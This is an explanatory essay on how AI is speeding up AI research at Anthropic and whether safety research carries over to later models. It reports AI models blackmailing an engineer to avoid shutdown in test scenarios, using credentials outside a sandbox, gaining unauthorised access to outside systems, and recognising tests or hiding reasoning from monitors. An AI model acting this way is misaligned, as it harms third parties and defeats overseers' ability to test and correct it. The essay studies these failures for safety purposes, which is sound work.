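The dependence on scale creates a problem for exploratory research, which usually starts with small experiments. Suppose a new method needs twice as much compute as the standard one in a lab's first test, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in scale, roughly as the Transformer's did. The two methods are equally efficient at 10 times the scale of the test. At 10,000 times, the new one is eight times as efficient, but a lab that judges ideas by a single small test would already have rejected it.

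Scaling tests reduce this risk and can cost little more than a single large test. If the largest test costs $1 million, two more at a tenth and a hundredth of its size add $110,000. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older chips, which would cost about $1,150 at $2 per chip-hour. Those experiments detected the difference between the LSTM and the Transformer, but the researchers already knew which comparison to make and how to train both models.

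Small tests are much worse at showing how large the eventual gain will be. Changing one exponent gap by 25% produced the 74-fold range in the estimate of total progress. A series of small tests can therefore justify a medium-sized one, but seldom a frontier-scale training run. This supports funding exploratory projects in stages and setting compute aside in advance for the ideas whose results improve fastest with scale.

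The history also weakens the case for spending the whole research budget on small refinements. Most of the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than half the compute, and combined, they saved less than their individual results would suggest. If a few large changes produce most of the progress, a lab could go years without finding one, and an average growth rate would poorly predict the return on its next project.

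## How much does today's AI speed up the research behind the next AI?

Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reached this conclusion after studying the company's internal data for about 11 weeks, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The true figure could be much lower or higher, and extra chips may explain part of the speedup. Nearly all the evidence comes from one lab and from tasks with clear answers, so it is a weaker guide to long-horizon research and safety.

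Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, and its own staff use the same models, some before release, to write training code, run experiments and interpret the results. If this helps them finish the next model sooner, that model can help them even more. The work that AI can't do limits the gain at each step, a constraint that computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude's share of new code at more than 80% and reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer. Claude's share was a few per cent before February 2025. Code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

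Some of the extra code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic had tolerated those errors until fixing them took little effort, so the fixes were presumably worth much less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

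Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold figure still implies a large gain. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's total output more than doubles in every economic model Kwa tried. For example, if coding and all other work matter equally and only coding rises eightfold, total output might rise to about 2.8 times its previous level (the square root of eight). Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

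In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with working without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast.

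People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) has tried to update the result, but many developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. Some also run several agents at once, which makes their hours hard to measure. METR believes the tools help more than they did in early 2025 but has no reliable figure. In May 2026, METR also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey of its staff for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

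Anthropic tests each new model on a task with a fixed goal. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would not speed up nearly as much.

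Claude is much less impressive at deciding what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

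Anthropic argues that this weakness may matter less than it seems, because major new ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence against this view when they ran experiments and traced most of the gain in training efficiency to just two changes. Both views could be right about different periods. AI that is good at execution should lead to an earlier next release, but it would help the search for a replacement for the Transformer mainly by making experiments cheaper.

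### The automation index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, estimates the share of the company's research and development that AI carries out. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none with full autonomy.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude used the findings to rate AI's involvement from AL0 (none) to AL5 (no people needed). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general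 instruction and people only supervise.

Claude is therefore the main judge of its own contribution. Using a separate copy helps only if the two copies don't share a bias. If Claude overrates itself by a similar amount every month, the index is too high, but its steep rise is probably real.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% took no staff time and everything else took as long as before, staff would work about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because people have to check Claude's work. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck.

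### METR's assessment

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

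The main public evidence is a comparison of growth rates on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

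Including unreleased models changes the result. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, in his view, the internal models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, which he says one could still argue from public models alone. Some researchers expected a much smaller speed-up, including Greenblatt, who forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

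METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. On its own, AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers told METR of "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Over a longer period, the outcome also depends on *r*, the returns to research.

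Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

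The estimate has consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The policy sets a threshold that is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up from AI had not yet reached twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in a private version of its report and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

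In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic's prospectus says only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too wide a range to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a rule that depends on that difference leaves a lot to the company's judgement.

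### Could reasoning models explain the change?

OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's models made a similar jump only in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responds to METR's assessment and suggests that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which benefited Anthropic about a year later than OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's jump to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time.

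This explanation fits Epoch AI's finding that progress accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. But AI assistance would probably produce a similar pattern, because Claude also does its best research work on problems with a measurable goal.

METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 is compatible with part of nostalgebraist's argument. They disagree about what keeps progress fast now, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. Another year of scores should help resolve this. A one-time change in training would leave Anthropic's models improving at a new steady rate, whereas growing help from AI should keep raising that rate, unless new improvements become harder to find just as quickly.

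### Credit for researchers and credit for chips

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong reason to expand this experimental compute as AI made its staff more productive. The argument uses a model of Greenblatt's:

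software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and by AI. The table shows what the model predicts for a fourfold increase in one input or both.

| Labour | Research compute | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Unchanged | 2.1 times |
| Unchanged | 4 times | 1.9 times |
| 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |

In this model, the value of another chip depends on the ratio of labour to compute. When AI multiplies labour by four, the lab has more ideas to test, so another chip becomes more valuable. If chips cost the same as before, the lab should add them until it has four times as much compute, which restores the old ratio. On a log scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the extra progress and compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives 44% to AI and 36% to compute. The other 20% still goes to the factors that METR had already set aside.

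The result depends on the price of additional compute, which probably rises as a lab expands, whether the lab buys more chips or takes them from training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives Tadepalli's answers to this and other objections. For rising costs to lift AI's share of the joint credit from 55% to 80%, the cost of an extra chip would have to go up about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. AI's share could also reach 80% if Anthropic was slow to move chips to research, but the company would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe of a company that must think about compute constantly.

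A higher weight on labour would also raise AI's share, but Tadepalli notes that labs spend less on staff than on research compute. Comments from Anthropic's researchers support the general picture. One told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

Anthropic's accounts provide a rough check on whether compute grew faster than usual. Spending on compute and infrastructure rose from about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third, an annual rate of more than eightfold, compared with the company's usual fourfold. But $5.0 billion of the third-quarter total went to expensive short-term capacity. If that capacity cost twice the normal price, compute grew at an annual rate of a little under fivefold, not far from the usual rate. The accounts don't show how much of the increase went to experiments.

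METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% may be compatible. In Tadepalli's account, the lab adds chips because AI has made its researchers more productive. Without AI it would have neither the extra labour nor the extra chips, so in that sense AI is responsible for the full 80%. The 44% is the better guide to what would happen if a law or a chip shortage held research compute at its old level, because a fourfold rise in labour would then bring only 2.1 times the progress. Tadepalli sees this as an argument for regulating research compute.

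The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much AI helps each researcher. Cotra works backwards from a doubling of overall progress:

1. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. Since training compute did not grow faster than before, methods must have improved more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times.
2. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and only labour has increased beyond its trend, labour must have risen by the square of that number. Using a wider range of 2 to 3 times for methods gives a rise of 4 to 9 times.
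3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But if experimental compute had grown as fast as labour, the squaring in the second step would disappear, and a labour increase of 2 to 3 times would be enough before allowing for harder ideas. A tenfold speed-up is also hard to square with the automation index. If the tenth of the work in which AI plays little part went no faster, staff could barely reach tenfold even if everything else took no time.

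Uncertainty about the overall speed-up matters about as much as uncertainty about how much of it to credit to AI. With METR's estimate of 1.9, AI's own contribution would raise the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate if AI gets 80% of the credit, and 1.4 times if it gets 44%. With the estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models, the pace would be 1.3 or 1.2 times the old rate.

### Does safety research speed up too?

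Some safety problems suit AI agents because a test can score the answer. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, a problem similar to one OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied. The worst expected result is the weak supervisor's own score, and the best is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between these scores in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. If the worst expected score was 60 and the best was 80, the human researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

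The agents proposed and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which matters more for safety than the score on the original test.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) extended this kind of work to ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy. AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced all ten in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is stronger evidence than a single success because the failures were varied and the agents were compared with skilled people. But someone had already defined each failure and found a way to measure it. Developers have no such measure for a model that hides its aims from them, which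 is partly why such a model is dangerous.

Choosing which safety research to do is harder to automate. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would match or beat the best model's score about 4% of the time, and the best of several guessing models would do so more often. Newer models have not done better. In Sarah Wang's rerun of the test, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored near chance.

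Poor judgement matters more as AI makes research proposals easier to produce. Suppose one proposal in ten is worth pursuing and a lab can test only half of them, so it pairs them at random and tests the one a judge prefers from each pair. If the judge is right 77% of the time, the share of worthwhile proposals among those tested rises from 10% to about 15%. If the judge is right 60% of the time, it rises to only about 12%. The lab can make up the difference by testing more proposals, which takes compute, or by having experts read them, which takes the staff time that AI was supposed to save.

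## Does safety research done now still work on later models?

Some of it does. Anthropic has developed training methods that improve Claude's behaviour in situations very unlike the training examples, and has applied them to each of its main models since Claude Opus 4.5. But nobody has shown how well such methods will work on much more capable models, and models increasingly recognise the tests that researchers would use to find out. AI agents can now fix some measurable failures quickly, but if a fix works on only one model, the lab has to find a new one for the next model.

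### What a later model can inherit

A team working on a later model can reuse training methods, measuring tools, training data and knowledge of how models fail.

A training method can stop working when people start using models differently. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a case at Anthropic. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations with a user. That had been enough for chatbots, but not for agents, which use software tools to complete tasks with little supervision. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. People may also be unable to judge the work of a model that knows more than they do, which would weaken methods that rely on people to rate a model's answers.

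Measuring tools include tests, monitors that check a model's behavior as it works, and instruments for looking inside it. A test becomes less useful when every model does well on it, or when descriptions of it get into the text that later models train on. Kutasov and colleagues avoided the second problem by using two models that had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the blackmail test. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning work only if the important steps are in the text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

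A lab can easily reuse training data for the next model. But the examples cover only situations that somebody thought of, and their quality depends on the model that wrote them. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one of the main datasets in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments over several rounds of drafting and correction, and a newer model could probably do it in fewer. The procedure for writing the data is therefore likely to stay useful longer than the data itself.

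Knowledge of how models fail probably stays useful longest. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that where safety training has a gap, a model falls back on what it learned in pre-training, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. A team training any later model can use that finding to decide where to look for failures. It helps less with failures nobody has seen yet. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

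### Training on reasons and training on test cases

Kutasov and colleagues studied which kinds of training improve a model's behaviour outside the situations in the training data. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before any extra training, the model took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

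The team first used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI turned down the harmful option. This lowered the rate only to 15%. The team then generated new responses under an instruction to think carefully about honesty, rules and human authority, and removed the instruction before training. In these responses, the AI made the same choices but explained the values behind them.

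Another dataset resembled the test even less. In it, a user describes an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the user faces the temptation and the model only has to reason well about it.

| Extra training data | Size | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases, right action only | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like cases, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
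| Test-like cases, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The fall from 15% to 3% is the clearest evidence that reasons matter, because the scenarios and choices were alike and mainly the explanations differed. The results were similar when the team cut the datasets to the same number of examples. The advice format was not enough by itself. Claude had compared each draft answer in that dataset with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why, and then rewritten the answer. When the team skipped the rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

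A good score is weaker evidence when the training resembled the test, so the team also ran an automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best in the audit, while training on test-like cases brought no such general improvement. Training on test-like cases can do harm, because the model may pass the test but still have the problem the test was meant to detect. This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained on such cases. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. These models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

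In a separate experiment, the team used training text that contained no conversations. It consisted of documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and none targeted blackmail.

Later training could have erased these gains. To check, the team took four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and put all four through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. The three kept their advantage over the fourth. This is encouraging because labs are expanding reinforcement learning faster than any other stage of training. But these tasks rewarded good behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

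They also have no systematic evidence about scale, since they ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that fixes AI agents devised for measurable failures also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But a larger model from the same period may have much more in common with the original than one trained two years later by different methods.

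Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic by December 2026. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some of Kutasov and colleagues' own results fit this, and suggest that training on reasons can be unreliable even if it works better than training on cases. In one sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the model had learned good behaviour partly as a feature of one character. Models also answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap remained in Opus 4.5.

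### Which research made a later model better?

In one test, Anthropic puts a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and counts how often the model uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, so the improvement is not limited to one model.

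Safety research may well account for much of the improvement, but the scores can't show that. Between two releases, a lab can change the pre-training data, the reinforcement learning tasks, the rewards and the safety training together. A more capable model may also find a permitted way to finish its task, and so have less reason to look outside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which could have lowered its rate without making it safer in ordinary use.

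To find the cause, Anthropic would have to train versions of Mythos 5.2 that each lack one of the changes. Even then, it might not be possible to say how much of the drop each change caused. Suppose that training on reasons alone would have cut the rate from 39% to 10%, that new reinforcement learning tasks alone would have cut it to 12%, and that the two together produced the 3.1%. The separate effects would add up to 56 percentage points (29 plus 27), but the rate fell by only about 36. Whichever change the lab added second would seem much less useful, because the first would already have removed most of the problem.

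A lab could measure durability by applying the same safety recipe to every new model after pre-training and comparing the result with a version of that model trained without the recipe. If the difference between the two versions shrank from one generation to the next, the recipe would be losing its effect. The lab would have to repeat only post-training, which needs much less compute than pre-training, but it would also need a test that still worked on the newest model.

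### Tests that models recognise

Safety scores are useful only if a model behaves in a test as it would at work. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider the possibility without believing it, and can believe it without changing its behaviour. But the figure makes good scores much harder to interpret. If *a* is the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, then:

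measured rate = *a* × rate when suspicious + (1 − *a*) × rate when unsuspecting

Suppose the model is suspicious in 96% of cases (*a* = 96%) and misbehaves in 3% of cases overall. With that overall score, its rate of misbehavior when it suspects nothing could be 3%, if suspicion makes no difference, or 75%, if it never misbehaves when suspicious.

Testers can look separately at the cases in which the model showed no suspicion of being tested, but a set of 100 would contain only four. A model that misbehaved half the time would behave well in all four about 6% of the time. Those four may also be unusual, and a model can suspect a test without saying so.

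A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 records, missed the earliest incident because it left out a set of evaluations that also had internet access. A later search of 481 million records found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Such records are valuable because the consequences were real, but a lab can study them only after the model has acted.

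Companies publish their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, but Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on those benchmarks. She adds that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. A lab could avoid training to the test by keeping some tests out of its training process entirely, as Kutasov and colleagues tried to do, but a model may still recognise an unfamiliar test as artificial.

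Researchers may be able to get round this by finding the internal activity that goes with suspecting a test, suppressing that activity, and running the evaluation again. If the model then misbehaved more, that would suggest its good score had depended partly on the suspicion, although suppressing the activity might also disturb the model in other ways. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* presents Anthropic's work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example of how interpretability can help with safety.

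### Low risk because of limited abilities

A model can pose little risk because it has good aims, because safeguards would stop it, or because it couldn't do much damage if it tried. The first two can be results of safety research, but the third disappears as models become more capable.

METR thinks the third reason currently matters most. Anthropic's August risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.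 Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly light and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

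A calculation with invented numbers shows why the source of the low risk matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned without anyone knowing, and a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe before people stopped it. The overall risk is 0.1%. If a later model is no worse aligned but its greater abilities raise the second figure to 30%, the overall risk becomes 3%. To bring it back to 0.1%, researchers would have to reduce the chance of hidden misalignment from 10% to about 0.3%. A safety method that carried over perfectly would only keep that chance at 10%, so the lab would also need new research.

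Part of Anthropic's case in the report is that experience with its earlier models makes severe, pervasive misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This reasoning is reasonable while each model resembles the last, but it gives little warning of a sudden change. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes that he thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but that he remains very worried about future ones.

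### Interpretability as a long-horizon programme

Interpretability could eventually provide evidence about a model that doesn't depend on how it behaves in a test. Its original aim was ambitious. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues compared the task to working backwards from a compiled program to human-readable source code (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). They hoped this would explain known safety problems, reveal new ones and perhaps let researchers anticipate problems in models not yet built. That last hope was a reason to start the research years before its results would matter.

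An early obstacle was that many of a network's neurons, its basic computing units, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the first model's activity into simpler parts, and studied those parts.

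The work produced detailed accounts of particular mechanisms, such as the one a model uses for a counting task. In October 2025 Anthropic also published evidence that language models can report on some of their own internal states. More recent tools turn a model's internal activity into words. One of these, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in the activity at one layer affect the model's output, and averages the estimates over many positions in text. It uses the average to translate activity at that layer into words for the concepts present there.

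Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. Some positions in the text give very noisy estimates, so the new method groups similar activity, makes an estimate for each group and learns how much weight to give it. In practice, it mostly discards the groups that produce poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. Researchers can reuse the procedure on other models, but they have to fit a new lens to each one.

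Anthropic's monitors for models in production now rely on tools that translate internal activity into text. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The programme aimed for a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult.

In December 2026 Lindsey announced that over the previous year the team had shifted its priorities to work that it expects to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, mainly detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and how training generalises. According to Smith, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had announced its own move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The DeepMind team had already published negative results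 for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

### The case for the shift

Labs have urgent uses for interpretability now. After an incident, investigators need to know whether a model pursued a harmful aim or misunderstood its situation, because each calls for a different response. The model's outward behaviour may fit both explanations. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a configuration error and not as evidence of misaligned goals, then later backed away from the letter. Better evidence of what was happening inside the models could have helped Anthropic get its first account right.

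Lindsey also points out that written reasoning is becoming less useful. If monitors that read text are becoming less effective, an imperfect tool that reads internal activity may be more valuable this year than a complete theory in ten years. Practical tasks also provide feedback sooner. A team can measure whether a monitor catches more misbehaviour, but may not know for years whether a partial explanation of a network is leading towards a full one.

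Short-term work also has less time to go out of date. If a lab releases a new generation of models every six months, and a technique has an 80% chance of still working after each release, the chance that it still works is 51% after 18 months and 11% after five years. Even work under the new priorities has to be somewhat durable, since a project that takes 18 months has to work on models that don't exist when it starts.

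### The case for continuing the longer programme

Findings about general principles may be more likely to survive each change of model. If the probability is 95% per generation, a finding has a 60% chance of still holding after five years. Nobody has measured these survival rates, and the choice between the two kinds of work depends heavily on them.

A monitor may catch a particular misuse, but it can't show that no others are possible. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that developers can currently discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, only by finding one that works. With a fuller understanding of the model's internals, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge the model has.

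The original goal may also be closer than it seemed when the labs changed course. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, helped find the circuit that researchers used to introduce superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now argues that he and others misread that evidence. Almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in the image model behind much of the early work, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design that left its size and training data unchanged. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable.

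Cammarata reports similar results for language models. In a small model Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a much larger and more recent model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures count each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. If the estimates are right, researchers may be able to study networks without first training a second model to untangle them.

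Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. Knowing what each neuron responds to would still leave much unexplained about how billions of parameters together produce a decision. But the claim is specific enough for other teams to test, and a lab that had stopped all longer-term work would have fewer people able to do so.

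The episode also shows that design changes can affect interpretability by accident. Engineers changed the image network to make it learn better, and its neurons also became easier to read. Another change could make future models harder to read, and outsiders might not find out for some time. testingthewaters considers it likely that at least some of Goodfire's results would transfer to the leading labs' models, but notes that nobody outside those labs can check, because the labs do not publish their designs. Independent researchers can continue the longer programme on open-weight models, but they would need the labs' cooperation to learn whether their findings hold for the most capable models.

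## Does safety research also advance capabilities, and the reverse?

Safety research often advances capabilities, and capability research can raise safety scores. The training method that taught chatbots to follow instructions began partly as safety research, and it helped turn language models into products. In a 2024 study of safety benchmarks, scores on about half of them mostly tracked how capable a model was. The amount of safety work a lab reports therefore depends on how it counts projects that advance both, and the total can rise without any fall in risk.

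### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning works only if someone can define the reward, which is easy for a game with a score and hard for a task like cleaning a table. A system that maximises a badly chosen reward may do something its makers never wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, cited this danger as a reason to learn the reward from people's judgements. Their method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), repeats three steps:

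1. The system acts, and the software selects pairs of short clips of its behaviour.
2. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the system trains to maximise the predicted reward.

The reward model turns rewards into predictions with this formula:

probability that a person prefers A to B = e^(reward of A) ÷ (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

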